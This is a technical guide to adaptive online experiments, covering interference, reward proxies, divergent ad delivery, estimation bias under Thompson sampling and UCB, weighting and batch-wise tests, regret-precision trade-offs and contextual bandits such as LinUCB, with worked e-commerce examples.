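A site might have 1,000 holiday flats for one weekend and 10,000 visitors, split evenly between two page designs. Design A leads 10% of its visitors to try to book and B leads 12%, which makes 1,100 attempts. If the flats are allocated at random among these attempts, B gets about 545 bookings and A about 455, so the test shows B ahead by 20%. But if everyone had seen A, the 1,000 attempts would still have filled every flat. B gains nothing for the site, because its extra bookings would otherwise have gone to visitors who saw A.

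A fixed split and a bandit both get this wrong, and comparing results within each day doesn't help, because the false gap is there every day. The sign of this problem is that total bookings stay the same as B's share rises. The usual solution is to randomise whole markets, such as by showing everyone in a city the same design, or to switch a whole market between designs from period to period. The test then has far fewer independent units. Twenty cities with thousands of visitors provide closer to 20 observations than to thousands, so a bandit has little data to adapt to.

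### Choosing what to reward

A bandit maximises the reward it receives, even when that reward poorly measures what the company wants. Suppose page B converts 12% of visitors but customers return a quarter of the orders, while page A converts 10% and customers return 5%. Then 9% of B's visitors and 9.5% of A's buy and keep an order. If the reward is a purchase, the bandit will move traffic to B, even though it produces fewer lasting sales. Later outcomes measure the company's goal better but take longer to arrive.

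Zhang and colleagues worked on this trade-off at Spotify, which wants to recommend podcasts that people return to over 60 days. They simulated Thompson sampling using real listening histories for 200 shows:

- When the reward was whether the listener came back the next day, regret kept growing steadily, so the next-day return was a poor proxy.
- When the algorithm waited for the full 60-day result, it did about as badly as the proxy until day 60 and then improved.
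- When it updated its forecast of the 60-day result with each new day of listening, its regret was only slightly higher than if it had known every result at once.

The third method relies on a prior, built from the histories of earlier shows, that describes how early listening predicts later listening. With an uninformative prior, the method did no better than waiting. In a version where one of 60 shows was replaced every day, waiting was no better than the proxy, because many shows left before their results were complete. The forecasting method had less than half the regret of either waiting or the proxy.

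Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users and adopted the forecasts for its podcast recommendations. The live system did not explore deliberately, so the test supports using early signals to forecast later ones but doesn't evaluate the bandit.

No single reward covers everything a company cares about, so experimenters also watch guardrail metrics, which the test isn't trying to improve but which must not get much worse. Examples are complaints, refunds and page loading time. Experimenters set a limit for each guardrail beforehand and halt the test if a variant crosses it. Because they check guardrails repeatedly, each one needs an interval that allows continuous monitoring, like the one in the Amazon rule.

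Adaptive allocation makes guardrails slower to detect harm. Suppose B doubles the share of visitors who complain, from 1% to 2%. With an even split, the shop has 80% power to detect this after about 4,600 visitors, of whom 2,300 have seen B. With Thompson sampling, if A's traffic falls off as estimated earlier, the same power takes about 9,400 visitors because too few see A for comparison. By then, about 8,000 people have seen B. A temporary allocation floor would shorten the wait.

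### Ad tests that compare audiences

The shop controls which checkout page each visitor sees, but it has much less control over who sees its ads on Facebook or Google. In a platform's A/B test, the platform first assigns each user at random to be eligible for one ad. Its delivery system then chooses which eligible users see that ad, partly by predicting who will respond. As a result, each ad reaches a different kind of audience, even during the test. Researchers call this divergent delivery, and Braun and Schwartz (2024) study it in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

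In one example, a landscaper tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. The platform may show the water-saving ad mostly to people interested in the environment, who might respond well to any ad from this landscaper.

The difference in audiences can even reverse the result. Suppose 4% of poets and 1% of quants click on an ad full of words, while 5% of poets and 1.5% of quants click on an ad full of numbers. The numbers ad is better for both types of user. But if 80% of the people who see the words ad are poets, compared with 40% for the numbers ad, the words ad has a click rate of 3.4% and the numbers ad 2.9%. This is Simpson's paradox again, with types of user in place of days. The shop could correct its data by comparing within days, but an advertiser can't compare within types because the platform doesn't reveal each user's type.

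Braun and Schwartz observed divergent delivery in 2018, when they tested job ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook. The ads reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for domestic violence officers, which pictured mostly women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers, which had a man in the foreground. This difference is small, but gender was one of the few characteristics that Facebook reported, and the differences that matter most for clicks may be in characteristics that it didn't report.

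A holdout group for each ad, made up of users the platform would otherwise have shown it to, gives a fair estimate of the ad's effect on its own audience. The two ads still aren't comparable, because their audiences differ.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, comparing audiences on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers that Meta's ad-ranking system uses to summarise a person. Most of them work for Meta, which gave them data that outsiders can't get. They found no meaningful imbalance in 3,204 tests of an ad against a holdout, but in 181,890 A/B tests between ads, 22% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful imbalance.

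Burtch and colleagues regard this as intentional, because an advertiser who will run the winning ad on Meta wants to know how the ad and its delivery perform together. They also tried to reduce it, and found no imbalance when both ads had identical objectives, targeting, budgets, bids and placements. But only three tests in their sample met those conditions, and they found 17 more over two years, so the evidence that careful settings solve the problem is thin. They don't claim that the settings remove divergent delivery completely.

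A platform test is therefore useful for choosing which ad to run on that platform, but it is much weaker evidence about which message persuades people better, for example on a poster or in a shop window. *Why an ad A/B test can compare audiences as well as creative* (Nordqvist, 2026) suggests comparing messages on their own by sending everyone who clicks the same ad to the advertiser's own website and randomising the landing page there. The platform still influences who clicks, but both landing pages get the same mix of people.

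## Estimating effects from data collected adaptively

If the shop has to rebuild its payment system to keep B, it needs to know how much better B is. After a fixed split, it can estimate this by subtracting A's average conversion rate from B's. After Thompson sampling, the same subtraction can be misleading, even if conversion rates stay constant, results arrive immediately and no user affects another.

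### Why ordinary averages come out low

Suppose A and B each succeed with half of all users. The first user gets A, the second gets B, and the third gets whichever variant did better, with a coin flip to settle a tie. The first two results have four equally likely combinations.

| A's first result | B's first result | Variant for the third user | A's final average, on expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
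| Success | Success | Coin flip | 0.875 |
| Success | Failure | A | 0.75 |
| Failure | Success | B | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | Coin flip | 0.125 |

The last column averages 0.4375, and B's average is the same by symmetry, although both true rates are 0.5. When A fails and B succeeds, A gets no more users and its average stays at 0. When A succeeds and B fails, A gets a second user, whose result lowers its average from 1 to an expected 0.75. The rule biases the average downward because it collects more data to correct good luck but not bad luck. If a coin flip always decided the third user's variant, the column would average exactly 0.5.

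A short formula covers the general case. Let n be the number of users who see a variant, m its average reward and μ its true mean. No rule can foresee the next user's outcome, so the expected total reward from the variant is μ × E[n]. The total is also m × n, so E[m × n] equals μ × E[n], and rearranging gives

E[m] − μ = −Cov(m, n) / E[n]

Reward-seeking rules tend to give more users to variants with higher averages, which makes the covariance positive and biases the averages downward. In the example, the covariance is 0.094 and E[n] is 1.5, so the bias is −0.0625.

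Averages still converge to the true rates if the rule keeps trying every variant, because the influence of the first few results shrinks to zero as results accumulate. But confidence intervals also narrow with more data, so they stay accurate only if the bias shrinks faster than they do.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, derived how fast the bias shrinks for UCB-type rules, which show the variant with the highest optimistic estimate. For two equally good variants whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the standard UCB rule leaves each average about 1/(2√(2 ln N)) standard errors too low after N users. The bias is 0.11 standard errors after 20,000 users and 0.09 after ten million. At either sample size, a one-sided 5% test of whether a variant falls below its true rate would raise a false alarm about 6% of the time.

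When one variant is clearly worse, its average is too low by about twice as many standard errors, roughly 0.22 standard errors after 20,000 users. Only a single best variant has a much smaller bias. More exploration reduces the bias, but halving the bias roughly quadruples the regret. These results don't cover Thompson sampling, which distorts the averages more.

### False alarms, missed differences and narrow intervals

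Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain why ordinary intervals fail under Thompson sampling when two variants are equally good. Suppose n_A of the first t users saw A and n_B saw B. For rewards with normal noise, the chance that the next user sees A is

Φ(√(n_B/t) × W_A − √(n_A/t) × W_B)

where W_A and W_B are the errors in the two averages, each measured in its own standard errors. More data make the errors smaller in percentage points but not in standard errors, so the allocation never stops responding to luck. The usual interval treats the number of users on each variant as if the experimenter had fixed it. Here the same noise that shifts the averages also decides those numbers.

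Reallocating once does little harm. If the shop's two pages were identical and it ran two batches of 1,000, reallocating between them, the ordinary 5% test would give a false positive in about 5.5% of runs. Reallocating after every user does much more harm. *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (Li, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) measured this in simulated classroom experiments. Each of 785 students either saw a prompt to explain an answer or did not, and the reward was a correct answer to the next question. The table averages 10,000 runs, and its last column shows TS-PostDiff, a modified rule described later.

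| | Even split | Thompson sampling | TS-PostDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, both success rates 50% | 5% | 13% | 7% |
| Power, rates of 55% and 45% | 80% | 56% | 79% |
| Students given the better version, same rates | 393 | 678 | 541 |
| Correct answers, same rates | 393 | 421 | 407 |

With Thompson sampling, 28 more students answered correctly than with an even split. But the test missed a real ten-point difference 44% of the time instead of 20%, and it detected a difference that did not exist more than twice as often as it should.

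The false positives come from variants that start unluckily and then get too few users to correct their low estimates. The lost power comes mostly from having few users on the worse variant. A better analysis can fix the false positives, but it can't recover data that the shop never collected. In a smaller simulation with 197 students, Thompson sampling failed to detect even a gap between 75% and 25% in about one run in twenty, while the even split essentially never missed it.

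Confidence intervals for a single variant's mean also become less reliable. Yan and Zhong simulated six variants, three of them tied for best, and counted how often the ordinary interval contained the true mean of one of the tied variants. Under plain Thompson sampling, nominal 95% intervals contained it clearly less than 95% of the time at every horizon they tried, and nominal 80% intervals fell well short of 80%.

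Adaptive allocation can help when variants are compared with a known benchmark. Li and colleagues simulated three variants and tested whether each beat a fixed standard of 50%. Three modified versions of Thompson sampling reached the target power with 115 to 118 participants, compared with 130 for an even split, and also earned more reward. Extra users on the leading variant are useful here because the benchmark is already known and doesn't need its own group.

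### Weighting each result by its assignment probability

If the shop logs the assignment probability for every visitor, it can remove the bias afterwards. Inverse probability weighting divides each observed outcome by the chance that the user had of receiving that variant. With Yₜ for the reward from user t and eₜ for the probability that user t would see A, the estimate of A's rate is

(1/N) × Σ Yₜ / eₜ, summed over the users who saw A

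The sum is divided by N, the number of users in the whole test, because the weights make up for the users who saw B. A user whose outcome on A would be Yₜ appears in the sum with probability eₜ and then counts as Yₜ/eₜ, so the expected contribution is Yₜ whatever eₜ was. Li and Zhao (2026) prove in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* that the estimate is unbiased under any adaptive rule with known probabilities above zero, even if the mix of users changes over time.

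The method therefore removes the 4.8-point gap that the pooled rates showed between two identical pages during the sale in the last section. Page A had 500 purchases when its assignment probability was 0.5 and 200 when it was 0.1, so its weighted rate is (500/0.5 + 200/0.1)/20,000, or 15%. Page B's is (500/0.5 + 1,800/0.9)/20,000, also 15%.

Inverse-probability weighting makes the estimate noisy. When A's probability is 1%, a single purchase on A counts as 100 purchases, so the estimate jumps whenever one occurs. The method doesn't work with rules that assign variants with probability 0 or 1, like UCB or the rule in the three-user example above, because no weight can make up for users who had no chance of seeing A. Wang and colleagues suggest using their formula to correct the bias of UCB rules directly.

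Augmented inverse probability weighting reduces the noise with a forecast fₜ of the outcome, made only from earlier data. Each user contributes fₜ, and a user who actually saw A also contributes (Yₜ − fₜ)/eₜ. The estimate stays unbiased even if the forecast is poor, and a good forecast makes Yₜ − fₜ smaller, so dividing by eₜ adds less noise. Suppose buyers spend $50 on average with a standard deviation of $10, and the shop is comparing average order values when A's probability is 10%. An accurate forecast cuts the standard error by almost 80%. For the shop's conversion rates, the reduction is only a few percent, because knowing that 10% of visitors buy does little to predict which ones will.

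A compromise is to give less weight to periods when A's probability was low. Niu and Ren's *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments* (2026) describes a family of such estimates, which includes the adaptive weights that Hadad and colleagues used for bandit data in 2021. The analyst computes the inverse probability estimate for each batch, then averages these with weights proportional to batch size times √e, where e is A's probability in that batch. Dividing by e multiplies a batch's variance by about 1/e, and weighting by √e multiplies it by e, which cancels the increase. A's probabilities in the shop's three batches were 50%, 16% and 9.6%, but with these weights each batch adds almost the same amount of noise to the estimate.

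When each batch contributes equally, the estimate's distribution is closer to a bell curve, which the usual confidence intervals require. But the weights depend on past results, so the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, and the guarantee holds only in large samples. Deliu, Williams and Villar (2021) report in *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* that the method can still produce too many false positives in small samples.

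Even when weighted estimates are unbiased, ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if the allocation meets some conditions. In *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments*, Sengupta, Khamaru and colleagues (2026) prove that the intervals are valid when the assignment probabilities stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1 and either the probabilities or the averages of their inverses stabilize. They apply the result to designs that keep two groups balanced, not to bandits.

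Li and Zhao's looser conditions let the smallest probability shrink towards zero if outcomes are bounded, but only more slowly than 1/√N, which is 0.7% for 20,000 visitors. The allocation must also either converge or depend only on fairly recent results. Thompson sampling violates the limit on small probabilities when one variant is clearly worse, because that variant's probability falls roughly as 1/N. An allocation floor fixes this but increases regret, as already described.

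### Comparing within each batch

Zhang, Janson and Murphy proposed a different remedy in 2020. Within one batch the assignment probabilities don't change, so the ordinary comparison between A and B is valid there. The analyst divides each batch's gap by its own standard error to get a score zₖ, then combines the K batches:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / √K

If the pages are identical, each score and Z are approximately standard normal, whatever split the earlier batches led to. The test also remains valid when conversion rates change from one batch to the next, because it only compares visitors within the same batch.

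The shop's run of 3,000 visitors, worked by hand, gives scores of 1.01, 0.77 and 0.46, which combine to 1.30. The table compares the combined score with the results of the other methods and of an even split of the same visitors.

| Allocation and analysis | Estimated gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, ordinary averages | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.75 |
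| Thompson sampling, ordinary averages | 1.93 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| Thompson sampling, adaptive weights | 1.90 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Thompson sampling, batch by batch | 1.89 | 1.46 | 1.30 |
| Thompson sampling, inverse probability weights | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.14 |

The standard error for ordinary averages is smaller than the ones below it, but it doesn't account for the adaptation. Showing A to only 756 visitors already widens the interval, and every valid method widens it further.

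Batch-wise tests need reasonably large batches. Deliu and colleagues found that with batches of three, the test had less than 10% power no matter how many batches the experiment contained. The shop's batches of 1,000 visitors are large enough, as long as a floor keeps some visitors on A.

Niu and Ren compared nine tests for experiments with one reallocation, using simulations and data based on a blood-pressure trial. For the weighted estimates, they replaced the usual threshold of 1.96 with one found by simulating the estimate's distribution when the variants are identical, since that distribution need not be a bell curve. No test was best in every setting. The batch-wise test could be more powerful for outcomes with few possible values, such as whether a customer bought something, and adaptive weights did better for continuous outcomes such as revenue.

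### Testing the allocation probabilities themselves

Under Thompson sampling, the probabilities also carry evidence, because a better variant tends to receive more than half the traffic. Deliu and colleagues turn this into the allocation probability test. It counts the updates at which the new variant's probability exceeded 50% and ignores the rewards themselves:

AP = number of updates with P(user sees B) > 0.5

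The analyst simulates the same algorithm many times with identical variants and declares B better if the real count is higher than 95% of the simulated counts. The shop can leave Thompson sampling unrestricted, so the test doesn't reduce sales. The test remains valid in small experiments if the simulation matches the real rewards.

With few updates, however, identical pages can produce even the highest possible count too often for the test to reject the hypothesis that they are the same. In the hand-worked run, B had more than half the traffic at both updates, which would happen in about 38% of runs with identical pages. Batches of 1,000 over all 20,000 visitors give 19 updates, and B would lead at all of them in about 13% of such runs if the running totals behaved like a simple random walk. The shop could therefore not reach the 5% level in either case.

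Deliu and colleagues suggest either accepting a higher false positive rate, which they consider reasonable for small pilot studies, or randomizing the decision in borderline cases. The test also doesn't estimate the size of the gap, so the shop can't use it to judge whether B is worth a new payment system.

### Changing the allocation to protect the analysis

The shop can instead make the data easier to analyse by mixing coin flips into Thompson sampling. TS-PostDiff, the rule in the classroom table, decides when to flip a coin from the size of the apparent difference. The experimenter chooses a threshold below which a difference is too small to worry about during the test, and for each user the algorithm does the following:

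1. Draw one plausible rate for each variant from its posterior.
2. If the two draws differ by less than the threshold, choose a variant by coin flip.
3. Otherwise, make two new draws and show the variant with the higher one.

After the shop's first batch, B leads by 2 points, with an uncertainty of about 2 points. With a threshold of 2 points, about 48% of visitors in the second batch would be assigned by coin flip, and A's share would be 32% instead of the 16% under ordinary Thompson sampling.

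As data accumulate, the rule moves towards an even split if the true difference is below the threshold and towards Thompson sampling if it is above. Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold at the largest loss per user that the experimenter would accept in return for better data. An experimenter who can't put a number on that loss can use a best guess at the true difference.

Simulations that resampled data from a real educational experiment, with 1,171 students and a 4.5-point gap between arms, compared TS-PostDiff with two simpler ways of adding exploration. With all three rules tuned to a 6% false positive rate, TS-PostDiff had 46% power, compared with 39% for assigning a constant share of students by coin flip and 37% for setting a floor on each arm's assignment probability. The three rules' success rates differed by no more than 0.2 points.

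When the variants are identical and one starts badly by chance, the draws move apart and the coin flips become rare, just when more users are needed on that variant. This is why false positives stayed at 7% in the classroom simulation. Li and colleagues studied the rule mainly with two variants and yes-or-no rewards.

*An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (Liang and Bojinov, 2023) proposes combining a bandit with coin-flip assignment, on a schedule the experimenter sets beforehand. The resulting confidence interval is meant to stay valid however often the experimenter checks it, so the test can stop as soon as the answer is clear. Such intervals are wider than those for a single planned analysis.

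Yan and Zhong change the draws instead. One version of their Thompson sampling multiplies the variance of every posterior by a factor that grows very slowly with the length of the test. The other keeps the variance but adds a bonus to each draw. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the bonus is √(2β ln N / n), where n is the number of users on that variant and β also grows slowly. Both versions favour variants with few users, so a variant with unlucky results is more likely to be tried again.

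In the long run, all variants tied for best get equal shares of users, and the number of users assigned to each worse variant becomes predictable. Ordinary averages and confidence intervals are then valid in large samples without weighting. In simulations, both versions had close to 95% coverage, a false positive rate near 5%, and more power than plain Thompson sampling.

The drawback is higher regret. Yan and Zhong's default factor is (1 + ln ln N)², which is about 11 for the shop. A would still get 38% of the traffic after the first batch. Ignoring luck, about 4,400 of the 20,000 visitors would see A, and the shop would lose about 88 sales, compared with 77 in the fixed test and roughly 35 under plain Thompson sampling. The shop would, however, get a more precise estimate than from the fixed test.

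### How much regret a precise estimate costs

The shop can see why precision costs sales from two short formulas. If n_A visitors see the worse page, regret is n_A times the gap Δ, and the standard error of A's average is σ/√n_A, where σ is the standard deviation of one visitor's reward. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the regret cancels n_A:

standard error × √regret = σ × √Δ

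Halving the error therefore requires four times the regret, whichever rule the shop uses to reach n_A. For page A, σ is 0.3.

| Plan over 20,000 visitors | Visitors to A | Sales lost | Standard error of A's rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1,700 | 34 | 0.73 |
| Fixed test of 7,680, then B | 3,840 | 77 | 0.48 |
| Thompson sampling with inflated variance | 4,400 | 88 | 0.45 |
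| Permanent even split | 10,000 | 200 | 0.30 |

These errors leave out the uncertainty about B and any extra noise from weighting, so they are the smallest each plan could achieve. In the middle two rows, the shop pays about the same amount and gets about the same precision.

Simchi-Levi and Wang proved a general version of this trade-off. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, they judge each combination of allocation rule and estimator by its regret and its worst error in estimating the gap between any two variants, comparing how fast each grows or shrinks with the horizon. A combination is on the frontier if no other does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A better rule can bring an inefficient experiment to the frontier but not past it.

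Low regret also makes allocation unpredictable. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, define a rule's instability as the largest standard deviation, over repeated runs, of the number of users assigned to a variant. They prove that worst-case regret times worst-case instability is at least a constant times N^(3/2), unless regret grows in proportion to N. A rule with the lowest possible worst-case regret, of order √N, must therefore have instability of order N, so in some situations the number of users on a variant will vary between runs by a sizeable fraction of the whole test. Their UCB-type rule stays within a factor of about ln K of this limit, where K is the number of variants, and has a setting that trades regret against instability.

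If the shop can put a relative value on error and regret, Lin and colleagues give a formula for the best constant share. With weight λ on the standard errors and 1 − λ on regret per user, the share for a worse variant is approximately

(λσ / (2(1 − λ)Δ))^(2/3) × N^(−1/3)

With equal weights, the shop would send about 14% of visitors (2,800 people) to A and lose 56 sales. The formula uses the gap, which the shop doesn't know, so the adaptive versions estimate it during the test.

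The section before last described mixing Thompson sampling with a shrinking share of even randomisation. Another version, the Neyman-Adaptive Rate Policy, also estimates how large the random share should be and gives noisier variants more of it. In a simulation with eight variants and 1,000 users, it had lower total estimation error than an even split (1.75 versus 1.79) and lower regret per user (1.41 versus 1.75). The variants' noise differed fourfold, which left room to improve on an even split. When the best variant stood out clearly, the simpler mixture did better on the combined measure.

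The frontier also assumes that the best variant is the same for everyone. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) cites an argument by Duan and colleagues that an experimenter can minimize regret and error at the same time if users' characteristics are diverse enough. With enough diversity, giving each person the variant that suits them puts some people in every variant without deliberate exploration.

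### What to record before the test starts

Most of these remedies need information that the shop can't reconstruct later, and an analyst who picks a method after seeing the data can pick the one with the most flattering answer. Before the first visitor arrives, the shop should write down:

- **The reward and the unit.** Specify the outcome, how long after the first visit it still counts, and whether one record is a customer or a visit.
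- **The quantity to estimate.** This could be the average gap over everyone in the test, or the gap in its final weeks if the shop expects a novelty effect.
- **The allocation rule.** Save the code version, the priors, the batch schedule, any floor, and the threshold or coin-flip schedule.
- **The log format.** For every user, including those who never buy, store the time, batch, variant and reward, and the probability of each variant at the moment of allocation. If the shop estimates shares by simulating draws, it should log the shares it actually used, and a floor should prevent any of them from being zero.
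- **The analysis.** Name the estimator, the weights, the test, and whether the test looks for a difference in one direction or both.
- **The stopping rule.** Fix the end date or number of users, or choose an interval that allows repeated looks.
- **The simulated error rates.** Run the complete procedure several thousand times on identical variants to check the false positive rate, and again with the smallest gap that matters to check power. Use realistic delays and daily swings in conversion, and keep the results with the plan.
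- **The decision.** State which estimate would justify rebuilding the payment system, and which page the shop will keep if the result is unclear.

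## Choosing variants by user characteristics

The methods so far are for finding one page to show everyone. In the first section's example, phone users convert better on B (14% against 8%) and desktop users on A (12% against 10%), so showing each group its better page produces 200 more sales than showing everyone B.

To find such a policy, the shop could run a separate bandit for each kind of visitor. That works for two kinds, but ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 kinds, and 20,000 visitors would average only about 20 per kind. Most contextual bandits instead fit a model that predicts the reward from the characteristics, so each result also informs the estimates for visitors who share some of those characteristics. A linear model of the ten characteristics has only 11 numbers to estimate per page.

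### LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling, line by line

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced LinUCB, a widely used algorithm of this kind, to choose news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. It writes a user's context as a list x of d numbers and assumes that the expected reward on each variant is a weighted sum of them:

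expected reward = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x_dθ_d, or xᵀθ for short

Each variant has its own unknown weights θ. For each variant, the algorithm keeps a d × d matrix M, which records the kinds of users who saw the variant, and a list c, which records the rewards from those users.

1. Start every variant with M = I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and c = 0.
2. When a user arrives, write down x.
3. For each variant, estimate the weights as θ̂ = M⁻¹c.
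4. Give each variant the score xᵀθ̂ + α√(xᵀM⁻¹x).
5. Show the variant with the highest score and observe the reward r.
6. For that variant only, add xxᵀ to M and r × x to c. Then return to step 2.

Step 3 is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with the coefficients pulled slightly towards zero. The pull comes from the I in step 1 and fades as data accumulate. The first part of the score in step 4 is the predicted reward, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when few similar users have seen the variant. α sets how much the algorithm explores. Li, Chu and colleagues give a formula, 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), that makes the bonus cover the prediction error with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5% this gives α = 2.36, but they warn that the formula may be too cautious in practice, and chose α by trial on a day of past data.

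Linear Thompson sampling changes only step 4. The regression in step 3 also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which the posterior for the weights is a normal distribution centred on θ̂ with a spread given by M⁻¹. So the algorithm draws one set of weights per variant and scores the variant with the draw:

θ̃ ~ Normal(θ̂, v²M⁻¹), score = xᵀθ̃

Here v is the standard deviation of one user's reward around its expected value, about 0.31 for the shop. As before, Thompson sampling mixes the variants within a batch of users with the same x, and the UCB rule doesn't.

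LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling can both show a new variant to many visitors before there is any data on it, as plain Thompson sampling does with a flat prior. Suppose the shop describes visitors with three numbers, each 1 or −1, and adds page C in the middle of the test. With α = 1, LinUCB gives C a score of √3, or 173 percentage points, so every visitor sees C until its first results come in. Linear Thompson sampling would show C to about 40% of visitors during that time.

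### One visitor with two features

Suppose the shop knows whether each visitor uses a phone and whether they have bought before. It sets x = (1, phone, returning), where "phone" is 1 for a phone and −1 for a desktop, and "returning" is 1 for a past customer and −1 for a new one. The leading 1 gives each page a base rate.

The first batch of 1,000 visitors sends 125 people of each of the four kinds to each page. Page A makes 50 sales, of which 20 are on phones and 32 are to returning customers. Page B makes 60, of which 35 are on phones and 32 are to returning customers. Because the groups are the same size, the 1s and −1s cancel, and M for each page has 501 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The list c holds total sales, phone sales minus desktop sales, and returning sales minus new sales:

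c for A = (50, −10, 14) and c for B = (60, 10, 4)

A returning customer now arrives on a desktop computer, so x = (1, −1, 1). The predicted conversion rates are

A: (50 + 10 + 14)/501 = 14.8% and B: (60 − 10 + 4)/501 = 10.8%

The uncertainty term √(xᵀM⁻¹x) is √(3/501), or 0.077, for both pages. With α = 1, LinUCB adds 7.7 points to each prediction, so A scores 22.5 to B's 18.5 and the visitor is certain to see A. Linear Thompson sampling multiplies 0.077 by v, which gives each prediction a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and A has the higher draw 88% of the time. If the shop left v at 1, the standard deviation would be 7.7 points and A would have the higher draw only 64% of the time.

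| Visitor | Predicted rate on A | Predicted rate on B | Chance of seeing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, phone | 5.2% | 13.2% | 99% |
| Returning, phone | 10.8% | 14.8% | 88% |
| New, desktop | 9.2% | 9.2% | 50% |
| Returning, desktop | 14.8% | 10.8% | 12% |

Plain Thompson sampling would have shown B to 84% of every group.

If the visitor sees A and buys, step 6 moves each of A's three weights by about 0.17 points. This raises the predicted rate on A by 0.5 points for other returning desktop customers and by 0.17 points for the two groups that share one feature with them, and lowers it by 0.17 points for new phone users, who share neither.

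Sharing also makes the estimates more precise. Estimating each group separately, from 125 visitors, would give a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the shared model. The gain is small here because the model has three weights for four groups, but it grows with the number of features.

### Regret against the best policy

Guarantees for contextual bandits bound regret relative to the best policy in some set. For LinUCB, the best policy gives each user the variant with the highest expected reward for their characteristics x. Compared with that policy, showing B to all 20,000 visitors has a regret of 200 sales.

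The bound is easiest to see with separate bandits. Suppose users fall into d groups of equal size and each group has its own bandit with K variants. Each bandit serves N/d users, so its worst-case regret is of order √(KN/d), and the d bandits together lose

d × √(KN/d) = √(KdN)

Li, Chu and colleagues state that an earlier proof for a similar algorithm also applies to LinUCB and gives the same rate, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the set of variants is fixed. In 2013, Agrawal and Goyal proved a bound of order D^(3/2) × √N for linear Thompson sampling, again ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the total number of weights. If each variant has its own weights, D is K × d.

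For the shop, K is 2 and d is 3, so the first expression is about 350 sales and the second about 2,100, before the unstated constants. Splitting visitors evenly at random would lose 400, so neither bound helps predict the shop's loss. Both do show that the loss per visitor shrinks towards zero if the linear model is right, and that each added feature raises the limit. The larger figure for Thompson sampling is only an upper limit, proved for a version with a deliberately widened posterior, so it doesn't imply that Thompson sampling loses more in practice.

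The linear assumption makes regret of order √N possible with little computation. Li, Chu and colleagues mention two more general algorithms that compete with any given set of policies. EXP4 also has regret of order √N, but its computing time may grow exponentially with the number of features. Epoch-greedy is practical to run, but its regret grows as N^(2/3).

### When the linear model is wrong

Suppose A converts 13% of visitors of every age, while B converts 10% of young visitors, 16% of middle-aged visitors and 10% of older ones. The three groups are equally large, and the shop codes age as −1, 0 and 1. The best straight line through B's rates is flat at 12%, so the model predicts that A is better for everyone. It therefore doesn't routinely show B to middle-aged visitors, although B is 3 points better for them. The shop loses 200 sales over the first 20,000 visitors and 100,000 over the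 first ten million, so the regret grows in proportion to traffic.

More data makes this worse in one respect, because the posterior narrows around the incorrect estimate of 12%. The remaining exploration doesn't help much either. A straight-line model's estimates are least certain at the ends of the age range, so the algorithm explores B mostly with the youngest and oldest users, who like it least.

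The shop can fix the error in this example by replacing the single age number with a 0-or-1 feature for each age band. A linear model with one feature per group can represent any set of group rates, so this removes the error, but the model has more weights to learn. The shop can also check for such errors by assigning a small random share of visitors to variants by coin flip and comparing predicted with actual conversion in each group. Here the middle group would convert at 16% on B, while the model predicts 12%.

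An inaccurate reward model can make the policy unstable. Each policy change affects which users see each variant, and therefore the data for the next regression, which can change the policy again. In *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing*, Vangara and Egg (2025) studied bandits at Adyen, a payments company that chooses how to process each card transaction so that more are approved. They concluded that algorithms built on regression models of the reward can make a policy's performance unstable over time, and called for more adaptable algorithms.

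### Yahoo's front page in 2009

The first well-known test of LinUCB used Yahoo's Today Module, a panel that featured one news story from a pool editors refreshed every hour. In May 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen stories to a random sample of its visitors. Li, Chu and colleagues tuned each algorithm on one day of this traffic (4.7 million events) and evaluated it on about 36 million events from the following week.

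Yahoo held more than a thousand facts about each reader, including sex, age band, location and about a thousand categories of past behaviour on its sites. The team reduced these to six numbers. Five measured how closely the reader resembled each of five typical readers, and the sixth was a constant. This kept d small, and the team also wanted to avoid storing and fetching large records for every page view.

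The table shows click rates as multiples of the rate for randomly chosen stories. In the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Rule | Uses reader features | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB | No | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Separate UCB for each of five reader groups | Yes | 1.781 | 1.398 |
| LinUCB, separate weights for each story | Yes | 1.795 | 1.382 |
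| LinUCB, some weights shared between stories | Yes | 1.730 | 1.482 |

LinUCB's click rate was 12.5% above that of ε-greedy, the figure usually quoted from the paper. It also beat the best possible rule that ignores the reader, which reached 1.615 with hindsight. But five separate bandits, one for each reader group, achieved an 11.6% gain without a linear model. Li, Chu and colleagues attributed this to their features. Most readers closely resembled one of five typical readers, so the features gave the linear model little information beyond the group labels.

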